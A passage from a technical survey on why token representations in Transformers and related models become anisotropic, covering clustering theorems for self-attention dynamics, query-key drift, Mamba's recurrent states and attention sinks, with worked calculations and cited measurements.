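Theories of untrained networks explain which networks will train, but training may change the weights so much that the predicted cosines no longer apply. Wu and colleagues measured four trained models, BERT, GPT-2, ALBERT and T5. In all of them, the matrix of token vectors kept its full rank, and its smallest singular value stayed well above zero, but the average absolute cosine rose with depth. This resembles the three-token example with a skip connection, where the tokens become nearly parallel but remain distinct. However, this rise isn't conclusive evidence of a shared direction, because a stretched cloud of vectors with a mean of zero also has high absolute cosines.

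A better test is to compare similarity within texts with similarity between texts, but the results are mixed. The vectors for words from the same sentence grew more alike with depth in Feng's bidirectional Llama, but Ethayarajh found that in GPT-2 they were no more alike than those for random words. So GPT-2's high average cosine can't come from each text's vectors converging to their own mean.

Attention could still contribute to a direction that all texts share. In many older models, including GPT-2, the value vectors contain a learned bias. Because attention weights sum to one, averaging leaves this bias unchanged, and every token in every text receives the same vector. Dong and colleagues treat biases as unimportant because they add the same vector to every row and so drop out of the residual they measure. But a vector shared by every row does affect the average cosine. A causal mask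 could have a similar effect in models that start every text with the same marker, since averaging would then draw all texts towards that first token. But trained models also give this token so much attention that it can slow mixing.

Averaging also can't explain why the average cosine drops sharply in the last layers of Pythia-6.9B and most of the models that Holmström and colleagues measured. Later layers must be removing the shared direction, which an MLP can do by adding a vector that points the opposite way. Recurrent networks also become anisotropic without attention, so averaging is best seen as one contributor, which is strongest when attention is diffuse and the rest of the network does little to counteract it.

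A small experiment suggests that training can change what determines how similar token vectors are. Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, compressed the attention matrices of several models by keeping only the largest eighth of their singular values. In untrained networks, this made the token vectors more diverse. In the trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the average cosine between tokens at layer 8 rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and attention became more diffuse. The discarded directions had apparently helped keep the trained model's attention selective. The exact figures are unreliable because the trained-model results come from only a few sentences, and the paper gives two different values, 4.21 and 3.16, for the uncompressed model's effective rank at that layer.

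Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, looked at the whole distribution of cosines instead of the average. They trained a GPT-2 with 350 million parameters from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In every layer they show, the most common cosine between two tokens was 1.0, despite the skip connections and MLPs. Not all pairs were this similar, and they describe the result as partial rank collapse, in which many tokens align with each other.

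They then changed the attention layers so that each one reuses scores from the layers before it. The peak at 1.0 disappeared, and perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, fell from 20.85 to 19.61. The improvement may not have come from removing the near-identical tokens, because the change also altered the balance between attention and the skip connection, and passing scores from layer to layer could help for other reasons. A vision Transformer without skip connections gives clearer evidence that depth can do harm. Its accuracy at sorting small images into ten categories rose from 55% with one layer to 64% with two, then fell to 49% with eight and to chance with twelve.

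Convergence to a single vector poorly describes groups like those in the trained GPT-2. Models that treat tokens as interacting particles can produce several clusters.

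## Clustering over depth: tokens as interacting particles

In the GPT-2 model that Masumura and Taki studied, many pairs of tokens pointed in almost the same direction but others did not, which suggests that tokens gather in groups. One branch of mathematics studies how such groups form by treating tokens as particles that move from layer to layer and attract each other through attention. Its theorems describe when tokens end up at a single point, when they form several clusters, and how long the clusters last.

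### From layers to time

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, start with a network that has only attention and skip connections. Each layer adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼVxⱼ to the vector of token i, where V is a square value matrix that includes the output matrix W_O. If we replace this one large step with many tiny ones, the layer number becomes a continuous time t, and the tokens follow

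dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ)

One layer corresponds to one unit of time. Each token's velocity depends on the positions of all the others, as in physicists' models of interacting particles.

The equation leaves out MLPs, LayerNorm, causal masks and all but one attention head. It also uses the same Q, K and V at every depth, as ALBERT does but most Transformers don't. The switch to continuous time matters less, since Geshkovski and colleagues say their proofs carry over to discrete layers with simple changes.

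### The value matrix determines the limit

If V is the identity matrix, the token vectors usually grow roughly as e^t. Dividing out this growth gives rescaled tokens zᵢ = e^(−t)xᵢ, which have the same cosines as the originals and follow

dzᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (zⱼ − zᵢ)

Each rescaled token moves towards the attention-weighted average of all the rescaled tokens, so their convex hull can only shrink. It would shrink to a point if the attention weights were fixed and positive, but it need not here, because the attention scores still depend on the unscaled vectors. For the same rescaled positions, a score grows as e^(2t), so by t = 3 it is about 400 times as large as at t = 0. Attention becomes so concentrated that each token follows only a few "leaders", and the hull stops shrinking before it reaches a point.

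Geshkovski and colleagues prove that every rescaled token then converges either to the origin or to the boundary of a convex polytope, provided that QᵀK is positive definite. In their simulations, the tokens almost always went to the polytope's corners, and there were often far fewer corners than tokens. The corners depend on the starting tokens, and the researchers see no general way to predict them without running the whole process.

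Suppose instead that V has one eigenvalue that is real, positive and larger in absolute value than all the others, and that Qφ · Kφ is positive, where φ is the corresponding eigenvector. The rescaled tokens, now e^(−tV)xᵢ, then approach at most three parallel hyperplanes. Simulations usually produced two, and a third through the origin appeared only for exceptional starting points. Some of ALBERT's trained value matrices meet the condition on V, as do about 14% of random matrices in 128 dimensions.

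Clustering near a hyperplane fixes only one coordinate, but it can still align the tokens' directions. In the unscaled vectors, the component along φ grows faster than any other, so tokens near a hyperplane that misses the origin end up pointing almost exactly along φ or against it. If all the tokens start on the same side, they stay there, and the cosines between them approach 1.

If V is minus the identity and QᵀK is the identity, all tokens shrink to the origin. We can't tell from this alone whether they become anisotropic, because vectors can approach the origin from any direction.

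### Tokens on a sphere

The polytope result relies on scores that grow without limit. LayerNorm prevents this kind of growth by rescaling the vectors that enter each attention block. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), the same four researchers therefore keep every token at length 1, on the surface of a sphere:

dxᵢ/dt = P(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ), with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ)

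P removes the part of the average that lies along xᵢ, so the token turns without changing length. Q, K and V are all the identity, and a fixed number β sets how sharp the attention is. This simplified LayerNorm has no learned gain, which is reasonable for the version of ALBERT examined because its gain is nearly the same in every coordinate (mean 0.44, standard deviation 0.008).

In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement leads all the tokens to a single point, whatever the value of β. The proof uses an energy, the sum of exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) over all pairs, which rises as the tokens move and is highest when they coincide. Every other arrangement in which the tokens could come to rest is unstable in some direction, so almost no starting arrangement leads to one. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reports that later work extended the result to the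 circle.

If V is minus the identity, the energy falls and attention makes the tokens repel each other rather than attract. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, found heads in ALBERT whose value matrices have only eigenvalues with negative real parts, so a trained model may contain both attracting and repelling heads.

If all the tokens start in one hemisphere, meaning that some direction has a positive dot product with every token, their distance from the final point falls exponentially. This rate, which the convergence theorem doesn't give, holds for any Q and K as long as V is the identity. Anisotropic tokens usually meet the hemisphere condition, since even at an average cosine of 0.5 between tokens, a typical token is 45° from the shared direction. In this model, attention would therefore strengthen an existing shared direction.

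Random tokens also lie in one hemisphere if they don't outnumber the dimensions. With twice as many tokens as dimensions, such as 1,536 tokens in 768 dimensions, the probability that they do is one half. However, the guaranteed rate of convergence falls exponentially as β increases, so the tokens may need far more layers to converge than a real model has.

### How long two tokens take to merge

With only two tokens, we can calculate the time exactly. Let r be their cosine, and let a be the weight that each gives to the other. Each token gives the remaining weight, 1 − a, to itself, but P removes that contribution. The first token therefore moves at velocity a(x₂ − rx₁), which changes the dot product x₁ · x₂ at a rate of a(1 − r²). The second token contributes the same amount, so

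dr/dt = 2a(1 − r²), with a = e^(βr) / (e^β + e^(βr))

Integrating from r = 0, where the tokens are perpendicular, gives these times:

| β | Starting weight on the other token | Time to r = 0.5 | Time to r = 0.9 | Time to r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| 9 | 0.00012 | 456 | 464 | 466 |

At β = 1, the tokens are nearly parallel after three units of time, or about three layers. At β = 9, the same change takes 466 units, and the tokens are still far apart for nearly all of that time. Going from r = 0.9 to r = 0.99 takes only 1.4 units at β = 9, compared with 1.2 at β = 1. Sharp attention therefore hardly delays tokens that are already close from merging, but it can keep distant tokens apart for hundreds of layers.

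With many tokens, this difference can produce clusters. Tokens that start near each other merge within a few layers, and the resulting clusters then attract each other so weakly that they seem to stand still.

### Clusters that last a long time

Geshkovski and colleagues saw this happen in simulations on a circle. The tokens settled into two clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9, and stayed that way for some time. Physicists call such a state "metastable" because it lasts for a long time before it changes. Eventually such clusters merge in pairs until only one is left.

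In real models, the metastable state probably matters more than the final one. Transformers typically have between 10 and 100 attention layers, according to *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025), so the process would stop long before widely separated clusters merged at β = 9. Rigollet considers several clusters desirable, and a single cluster would erase the differences between tokens.

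The theory of metastable clusters is incomplete. Karagodin and colleagues describe two partial results from 2024. Geshkovski and others proved that tokens which are already nearly clustered form tight clusters and stay in them for an exponentially long time. Bruno and others proved that tokens spread almost evenly over the sphere form loose clusters. These loose clusters may not be tight enough for the first theorem to apply, so no one has proved the whole sequence from an even spread to lasting clusters.

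Another difficulty is that tokens may not split into groups in high dimensions. If they start exactly perpendicular, symmetry keeps the cosines of all pairs equal at all times, which rules out separate groups. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that random tokens behave almost the same way when the number of dimensions is large enough for the given number of tokens and β. But on a circle, some random tokens always start closer together than others, and these become the first clusters.

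Clusters could still form in real models, where the starting vectors are not random and related words may already have similar embeddings. Simulations with random query, key and value matrices also showed metastable regions for 32 tokens in 128 dimensions. But the clearest pictures of long-lived clusters come from a two-dimensional space, where such clusters form most easily.

The two-token calculation also overstates how well sharp attention keeps the tokens of a long text apart. For n tokens that start perpendicular, their common cosine r follows

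dr/dt = 2e^(βr)(1 − r)((n − 1)r + 1) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βr))

With n = 1,000 and β = 9, r reaches 0.5 after about 21 units of time instead of 456. Each token gives very little weight to any one other token, but the other 999 together receive 11% of its attention. Longer texts therefore need sharper attention to keep their tokens apart. This agrees with Giorlandino and Goldt's finding that the critical size of the attention scores grows with sequence length.

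### Causal masks and opposite clusters

In the sphere model with a causal mask and V equal to the identity, the first token attends only to itself and never moves. Karagodin and colleagues prove that all later tokens almost always converge to its position, whatever Q and K are, just as they do without skip connections.

Long-lived clusters also appear along the way. In a simulation of 200 tokens on a circle with β = 64, seven clusters had formed by t = 150 and had barely moved by t = 500. Many of them formed around tokens that started at least half a radian from the tokens before them. At most 12 tokens can be that far apart on the circle. Karagodin and colleagues compare this with Rényi's parking problem, in which cars arrive at random places along a street and park only if there is room. They proved part of this account, but much of it rests on simulation.

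If V has one leading eigenvector ξ with a positive eigenvalue, the first token turns towards ξ or −ξ, because its component along ξ grows fastest. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that when the eigenvalues of V are all positive and different, all other tokens also end up at ξ or −ξ, which would give two clusters on opposite sides of the sphere.

In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) prove much of this conjecture. They require V to be symmetric but allow Q, K and V to change over time, as long as V's eigenvectors stay fixed and its largest eigenvalue stays positive. They report that earlier work showed that the tokens form only one cluster, at ξ, if they all start in a single hemisphere.

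These results could help explain why unrelated texts share a direction. When V is the identity, the final point depends on the text's own tokens, so two texts generally end up at different points. When V has a leading eigenvector, tokens from every text end up on the same line, which is determined by the weights. A high average cosine between texts would still require most tokens to end up at the same end of that line.

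### Infinitely many tokens, and tokens with positions

Some mathematicians replace the individual tokens with a continuous density, as if the text were infinitely long. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a density converges to a single point if β is small enough and the starting density's mean isn't zero. After an initial period, its distance from that point is at most a constant times e^(−t/100). This bound falls by a factor of only 2.7 in 100 layers, but the real convergence may be much faster.

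The result can't extend to all values of β, because for β of 100 or more, Chen and colleagues construct a state that has more than one cluster and never changes. With finitely many tokens, almost every starting arrangement eventually reaches a single cluster for any β, so the outcome can change when the number of tokens goes to infinity.

In *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025) return to the model without LayerNorm and study how the encoding of word order affects it. They find that absolute encoding, which adds a position vector as in the original Transformer, has little effect on how the tokens move. Rotary encoding, which most recent language models use, rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position, and this makes the tokens more likely to diverge.

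"Diverge" here means that the vectors grow without limit. In the simulations, diverging tokens split into a few groups, and the tokens within each group moved in the same direction. The finding therefore doesn't show that rotary encoding reduces anisotropy.

### A single cone or several clusters

A single tight cluster is a narrow cone, so its average cosine is close to 1. Several clusters can have any average cosine from 0 to nearly 1, depending on where they are and how many tokens each contains. If the clusters are perfectly tight, the representations can still have very low rank, which here means the number of dimensions that the token vectors fill:

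| Arrangement of the tokens | Average cosine | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 1 | 1 |
| Two opposite clusters of equal size | 0 | 1 |
| Two opposite clusters, with 90% and 10% of the tokens | 0.64 | 1 |
| Four perpendicular clusters of equal size | 0.25 | 4 |
| Seven equal clusters, evenly spaced around a circle | 0 | 2 |

Average cosine does not detect the anisotropy of two equal and opposite clusters, but IsoScore does, giving them its minimum score of 0. The theorems about a single cluster therefore predict a shared direction, while those about several clusters mainly predict that the representations fill few dimensions. The high average cosines in real models need a further explanation, such as unequal cluster sizes or a vector that all the tokens share.

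The distribution of cosines gives a better test. If tokens form k tight clusters of equal size, about 1/k of all pairs have a cosine near 1, and the cosines of the other pairs depend on how far apart the clusters are. A mean shift without clusters instead produces a single peak, which moves towards 1 as the shift grows.

### Evidence from trained models

Geshkovski and colleagues ran one randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT's 24 layers and plotted the distribution of cosines between all pairs of tokens. The share of pairs with cosines near 1 grew with depth, and it grew further when they applied the shared layer up to 48 times.

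This matches the theory's prediction, but it comes from one text. Attraction between tokens also isn't the only possible cause. Applying the same layer repeatedly can turn each token towards that layer's leading direction even if the tokens don't interact, just as the lone first token turns towards ξ. A bias vector that the layer adds to every token would also raise all the cosines. Subtracting the mean vector over many texts would remove a shift that all texts share, and changing some tokens in a text would show how strongly they pull on the others.

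Pham and colleagues tested a 24-layer model trained on WikiText-103. They constrained its weights to meet versions of the theory's conditions for convergence or divergence. Without LayerNorm and MLPs, the token vectors shrank or grew as the theory predicts. Token vectors also grew in the ordinary pre-trained GPT-2 without those parts. In the complete 24-layer model, groups of tokens with similar directions persisted in the later layers.

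The result for the complete model is the most relevant to real Transformers, because it shows that LayerNorm and MLPs don't necessarily break up the groups. But the model's weights were still constrained, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to such groups. The GPT-2 test concerns vector lengths in a damaged model, so it is only indirect evidence about vector directions in a working one.

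In most Transformers, each layer has its own value matrices, so the leading eigenvector can change from layer to layer. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to a ball on a hill whose top keeps moving. The ball would roll off one side if the top stayed still, but it can stay near the middle if the top moves back and forth fast enough. Tokens might likewise never reach ξ or −ξ when the eigenvector keeps changing, which is why the proof needs fixed eigenvectors.

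The number of layers is also an imperfect measure of time in the theory. Because the residual stream usually grows with depth, later layers may rotate a token's vector much less than one unit of time would. Rigollet finds that the common ways of normalising all lead to clustering, but at different speeds. A 48-layer model could therefore behave like a much shallower one in the theory.

Separate clustering within each text also can't explain Ethayarajh's finding that, in GPT-2, words from the same sentence are no more alike than random words. A direction fixed by the weights would fit this finding better, although a shared bias is a simpler explanation. The theorems for constant weights don't predict the drop in average cosine similarity in the late layers of many newer models.

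The particle model also takes the sharpness of attention as given. The parameter β, which represents the size of the attention scores, determines whether tokens merge in three layers or stay apart for hundreds. In a real model, those scores depend on the lengths and directions of the queries and keys, which change during training.

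## Drift of queries and keys towards sharp attention

An untrained Transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, and training makes it sharper. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey and colleagues argue that this sharpening is a source of anisotropy. They say that a head's mean query and mean key drift away from the origin along the same line. The dot products between queries and keys become large, which allows sharp attention, and the hidden states they are computed from also become anisotropic. A short calculation shows that one step of this argument fails for the model whose training they followed, though a narrower version of the argument still holds.

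### Models without rare words

Godey and colleagues found anisotropy in four models that build their representations from characters or bytes, which suggests that rare words are not its only cause. When they ran WikiText-103 through CharacterBERT, CANINE, MANTa-LM and ByT5, all four had high average cosines in at least one layer. The models that also predict characters or bytes seemed to be more anisotropic than those that predict words or parts of words, and ByT5's decoder had extremely high cosines.

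This makes rare words unlikely to be the only cause, but frequency could still contribute. Some characters and bytes are also far more common than others, so storing a baseline score for each would help a model predict them.

Speech models gave a similar result. In wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Image models varied more. Of the four tested on ImageNet photos, BEiT and DeiT were anisotropic in some layers, ViT had low cosines throughout, and MiT was close to isotropic.

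For comparison, Godey and colleagues tested five image models based on convolution, which combines the vectors of neighbouring positions with fixed learned weights. Four were isotropic, and the exception, ResNet-50, became more isotropic with depth. Some of these networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean over many inputs, but ConvNeXt is isotropic without it.

The contrast between attention and convolution is not clean, because one of the four isotropic networks, CvT, is a vision Transformer with added convolutions and so contains self-attention. CvT, MiT, ViT and the nearly isotropic outputs of the large Pythia models are all evidence against the claim that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention. The measurements also differ, because Godey and colleagues flattened each convolutional network's output for a whole image into one vector but compared single tokens in the Transformers.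 This probably matters little for a shared direction, since flattening would leave the expected cosine unchanged if every position in every image held the same vector plus independent noise.

To test whether the anisotropy in all these models is a mean shift, they also correlated the average cosine with the length of the mean vector across each model's layers. Several models, including CANINE-c, HuBERT and Whisper-base, showed no significant correlation, so they concluded that drift doesn't always accompany anisotropy. But a high average cosine always implies a shared direction, because it is effectively the squared length of the mean unit vector. The length of the ordinary mean vector also depends on the lengths of the individual representation vectors, which change from layer to layer and can hide the correlation.

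The test is also noisy because each model has few layers. An earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), linked drift to anisotropy in some convolutional networks but not in vision Transformers, while the 2024 version reports the reverse.

### Nearly identical states without attention

Mamba, a language model without attention, shows that a network can be extremely anisotropic for other reasons. It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a state h of fixed size, which it updates by

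h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t u_t

where u_t comes from the current token, A_t controls how much of the old state remains, and B_t determines how the new token enters. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, took a trained model with 130 million parameters and compared its final states after different sentences. The average cosine was 0.9999, even for sentences about cats, quantum mechanics and stock markets.

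These are raw recurrent states, not representations in a residual stream. Each one accumulates information from a whole sentence, which raises cosine similarities, just as averaging token vectors over a sentence does.

The model's output vectors correspond more closely to a Transformer's hidden states, but the evidence on them is inconsistent. Wagh and Singh averaged the outputs over each sentence and found a mean cosine of 0.45 for ten unrelated sentences, but 0.997 for 1,500 sentence pairs from a standard similarity test. They conclude from the first figure that the anisotropy is specific to the raw state, but the second figure contradicts this. RoBERTa, which does use attention, had a mean cosine of 0.984 on the same pairs.

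Wagh and Singh suggest that B_t pushes every token's contribution in a similar direction and that the slowly decaying state accumulates these contributions. They haven't tested this explanation, and they studied only one model, but the finding agrees with the earlier results on recurrent networks.

### A bias added to an untrained block

To isolate the effect of drift, Godey and colleagues took a single Transformer block with BERT's random initial weights. They drew 16 sequences of 512 token embeddings at random, added the same vector b to every token, and made b longer and longer.

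The output's average cosine was slightly higher than the input's at every length of b. Averaging alone could explain this, since an untrained head adds nearly the same vector to every token in a sequence. Attention became sharper as b got longer, with higher maximum weights and lower minimum weights, but the effect was small when b was short.

The sharpening depends on where BERT applies LayerNorm. BERT normalises after attention, so b enters the attention block at full length and every query contains the growing vector W_Q b. Most newer models normalise before attention, which fixes the length of the input, so the differences between tokens shrink as the shared component grows. With random weights, the variance of a query's scores across keys is proportional to 1 − A, where A is the average cosine after LayerNorm. At A = 0.9, the standard deviation of the scores is about a third of its value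 at A = 0, so attention is softer. For the same reason, Giorlandino and Goldt's threshold for sharp attention rises with the average cosine.

The experiment also produced what Godey and colleagues call a fixed point, a length of b at which the block's outputs are on average as long as its inputs. This length is of the same order of magnitude as that of hidden states in trained BERT, and they suggest that representations stabilise there. A simpler explanation is that a BERT block ends with a LayerNorm, which before training gives every output a length of about 28. Inputs that start shorter and keep growing must reach that length at some point.

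### Mean queries and keys during training

The strongest evidence for drift comes from MultiBERT, a set of BERT replications with saved checkpoints. Godey and colleagues ran 128 samples from WikiText-103 through the checkpoints of one replication and computed each head's mean query and mean key over all tokens.

In almost every head, the mean query and mean key moved towards the same line during training. They tended to point in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last layers. In one head, they began drifting towards the same direction within the first few steps, while in another they began drifting towards opposite directions only after 8% of training. Each head has 64 dimensions, so the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.125, and consistent alignment is very unlikely to be chance. The other replications showed similar trends.

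Over the same period, the dot product of the two means grew in absolute value, and the entropy of the attention weights fell overall in every layer. Godey and colleagues conclude that the drift makes sharp attention easier by enlarging the scores.

They describe their work as correlating factors rather than identifying causes, and acknowledge that they haven't proved that sharp attention requires anisotropic queries and keys. They also couldn't repeat the analysis for speech or images because they found no public training checkpoints. The 2023 version, which had no training results, left open whether drift sharpens attention or a need for sharp attention causes drift.

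### The product of the means cancels

We can test the mechanism by writing each query and key as a mean plus a deviation, qᵢ = q̄ + q′ᵢ and kⱼ = k̄ + k′ⱼ. Leaving out the division by √d_k, the score that token i gives to token j is

qᵢ · kⱼ = q̄ · k̄ + q′ᵢ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ⱼ + q′ᵢ · k′ⱼ

The first two terms are the same for every key j, so they don't affect the attention weights, just as in the expansion behind Dong's theorem. The other two add up to qᵢ · k′ⱼ, so the mean key doesn't affect the weights.

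Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) rely on this cancellation in *SageAttention2*, which speeds up attention by storing queries and keys as 4-bit numbers. They observe that different tokens have highly similar queries and highly similar keys in the language model Llama 3.1 and the video model CogvideoX. The shared part would use up most of the range of a 4-bit number, so they subtract the means first. They then add back q̄ · k′ⱼ and ignore the two constant terms.

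The growing dot product that Godey and colleagues measured is q̄ · k̄, the first of the terms that cancel. The cancellation is exact in MultiBERT because BERT encodes positions by adding vectors to its input. So q̄ · k̄ can't sharpen attention by itself, however large it becomes.

Drift can sharpen attention only through q̄ · k′ⱼ, which gives some keys higher scores from every query. Suppose a head has 64 coordinates, and q̄ and k̄ both have length 10 and point the same way. Their product adds 100/8 = 12.5 to every score, which doesn't change the attention weights. But if the keys have a standard deviation of 1 along this direction, q̄ · k′ⱼ adds a term to the scores with a standard deviation of 10/8 = 1.25. All else being equal, a key two standard deviations above the mean then gets about 12 times as much weight as an average key. Doubling the mean query raises this ratio to about 150, while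 doubling the mean key doesn't change it.

The alignment of the two means does matter if a few keys lack the shared component. If q̄ and k̄ point in opposite directions, so that ordinary keys score −12.5, a key with no component along this line scores 0 and gets about 270,000 times as much weight as an ordinary key. In the expansion, this advantage appears in the term q̄ · k′ⱼ, because the unusual key deviates from the mean by −k̄.

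This explanation is much narrower than the original one. Drift can make all tokens attend to the same few keys, but it can't make a verb attend to its own subject, because that requires different queries to favour different keys, which only q′ᵢ · k′ⱼ allows. Attention entropy is low in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two cases also affect the hidden states differently, because when all tokens put their weight on the same keys, the head gives each of them nearly the same output, which tends to draw their vectors together.

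### Why the means might still align

If q̄ · k̄ has no effect, it is puzzling that training aligns the two means. The alignment could be a side effect of the gradients. Write gᵢⱼ for the derivative of the loss with respect to token i's score for key j. Shifting all of token i's scores equally changes nothing, so gᵢⱼ sums to 0 over j. Up to a constant, the gradient for key j is

Σᵢ gᵢⱼ qᵢ

These gradients sum to 0 over the keys of a text, so the loss doesn't push the mean key directly. But each gradient is a combination of queries, so if the queries have a large mean, the keys will tend to move along it, some forwards and some backwards. All the keys depend on the same matrix W_K, so these movements affect each other and may not cancel in the mean. The mean key could therefore drift with or against the mean query without any benefit to the model. This is a conjecture, but it would account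 for both kinds of head in MultiBERT.

There is also a gap between drifting queries and anisotropic hidden states. With x̄ for the mean input to the attention block and b_Q for the learned query bias,

q̄ = W_Q x̄ + b_Q

BERT has query biases, which could give all queries a common component even if the hidden states had none. In a model without query biases, such as Llama, the mean query can be non-zero only if x̄ is. A head can then favour certain keys for all queries only if the hidden states share a component. This is the strongest argument for linking attention to anisotropy, but it doesn't explain average cosines near 1, because a small shared component is enough if W_Q amplifies it.

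### Rotary encoding changes the calculation

Rotary encoding divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate fast and others slowly. A mean key that is constant before the rotation is no longer constant afterwards, so the product of the original means no longer cancels. Pair f contributes

‖q̄_f‖ ‖k̄_f‖ cos(ω_f Δ + φ_f)

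where Δ is the distance between the two tokens, ω_f is the pair's rotation per token and φ_f is the angle between the means before rotation. This contribution changes from key to key because Δ does.

Suppose the mean query and mean key each have length 5 in a pair of coordinates that rotates by one radian per token, and that they are aligned at a distance of 0. Their dot product is 25 at that distance and about −25 at a distance of 3. In a head with 128 coordinates, this difference alone gives the nearer key about 80 times as much weight as the farther one.

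*TriAttention* (2026) reports that trained models use this effect. It measures concentration with R, the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. In Qwen3-8B, R exceeded 0.95 in about 90% of heads and was nearly the same for mathematics, code and chat. If the vectors are equally long, an R of 0.95 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.90. In three models, scores predicted from only the mean query and mean key correlated with the actual scores at above 0.5 on average. Adding a constant to all of a query's scores changes neither the correlation nor the softmax output, so this result concerns the differences between scores that determine attention.

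In rotary models, drift can direct attention to particular distances. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) examines heads that attend to tokens a fixed distance back. In Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, the queries and keys of these heads lie almost on a single line before rotation. Removing the fast-rotating pairs weakened the pattern, and the slow pairs mattered least. This follows from the expansion, because a slow pair barely turns over a short distance, so its contribution stays nearly constant. Godey and colleagues' explanation therefore fits these models better than it fits BERT, although the resulting preference still depends on position rather than on what the tokens mean.

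### Other ways to sharpen attention

Attention can also become sharper without any drift. The simplest way is to multiply W_Q or W_K by a constant greater than 1, which enlarges all the scores. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) reports that raising the learning rate of the query and key parameters by factors of 20 to 100 on three language tasks made attention substantially sharper while accuracy stayed comparable. The proposed explanation is that the queries and keys grew in scale.

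Growth in scale would also lengthen the mean query and mean key. Their dot product would then grow while entropy fell, as in MultiBERT, even if the means didn't contribute to the sharpening. Growth in scale wouldn't change the angle between the means, so their alignment would still need a separate explanation.

Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, trained small GPT-style models to predict characters and intervened directly on their queries and keys. They measured the participation ratio of the queries and keys, a quantity that drift doesn't affect. In most layers, the queries spread over more dimensions during training and the keys over fewer.

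They then changed the training of an eight-layer model, with five random seeds for each change. To narrow the keys, they repeatedly shrank all but the 32 largest singular values of W_K and rescaled the matrix. In another variant, they repeatedly restored W_K's original singular values.

| Change during training | Attention entropy | Standard deviation of scores | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
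| None | 2.19 | 4.43 | 1.207 |
| Narrow the keys | 2.08 | 5.41 | 1.227 |
| Restore W_K's singular values | 2.29 | 3.59 | 1.216 |
| Freeze W_K | 2.60 | 3.21 | 1.217 |
| Freeze W_Q | 2.55 | 3.59 | 1.220 |
| Weak alignment penalty on W_Q and W_K | 2.18 | 4.68 | 1.215 |

Attention became sharper when the keys were narrowed and softer when they were kept broad, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the keys controls sharpness. But freezing the query matrix softened attention almost as much as freezing the key matrix, so it isn't clear that the keys matter more than the queries. The alignment penalty had little effect. This is only weak evidence that alignment doesn't matter, because the penalty was small and compared the two weight matrices rather than the mean query and mean key.

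The trend also changes over longer training. In GPT-2, the queries' spread rose relative to the keys' in the first few percent of training, then the gap between them shrank. The gap grew over the whole run in only one of six series of public checkpoints.

Changing W_K affects both q̄ · k′ⱼ and q′ᵢ · k′ⱼ, so none of these interventions separates the two. One could separate them in a trained BERT by subtracting the mean query from every query and recomputing the attention weights. A large rise in entropy would show that the attention relies on q̄ · k′ⱼ, which is the same for every query. If entropy barely changed, the drift would be mostly incidental to the sharpening.

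### Keys that score highly with every query

The closest thing to this test is a follow-up study of Llama models. Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Filters*, acknowledge that the 2024 paper didn't offer a clear interpretation of the drift in terms of attention. They found that each head's queries have a non-zero mean along essentially one direction, u. Averaged over queries, the score of key j is therefore approximately

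κ (u · kⱼ)

where κ is a positive constant for the head. This is q̄ · kⱼ, which differs from the surviving term q̄ · k′ⱼ only by a constant.

In most heads of Llama-3.2-1B, this projection predicted how much attention a token received noticeably better than the key's length did. Godey and colleagues used it to save memory during text generation by discarding the stored keys with the lowest projections, along with their values. A model that kept only 1 in 32 key-value pairs still found a fact hidden in a long text 99% of the time. What the queries have in common is therefore a good guide to which tokens must be kept, at least in the Llama family. The method's advantage over others was less clear in Qwen-2.5, which adds biases to queries and keys, and it failed in early tests on OLMo 2, which normalises them.

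In the vast majority of heads, the mean key points against u, so an ordinary key gets a negative score from an average query. The keys that differ most from the mean therefore receive the most attention. *KeyDiff* (2025) uses this relation to choose which keys to keep, namely those with the lowest cosine similarity to the mean key. The first token's key is often one of these, and *ValueDiff* (2026) treats a first-token key that points away from the mean of the other keys as the signature of an attention sink.

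## Sink tokens and very large activations

The first token's key often stands apart from the others because the token acts as an attention sink, receiving much of the attention whatever its content. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that in Llama 3.1 405B almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the special marker that opens the text. Sinks matter for anisotropy because, in many models, the first token's representation is so long that it dominates some measures of spread. They also take attention away from the other tokens, whose representations then mix less.

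### How a sink keeps a head inactive

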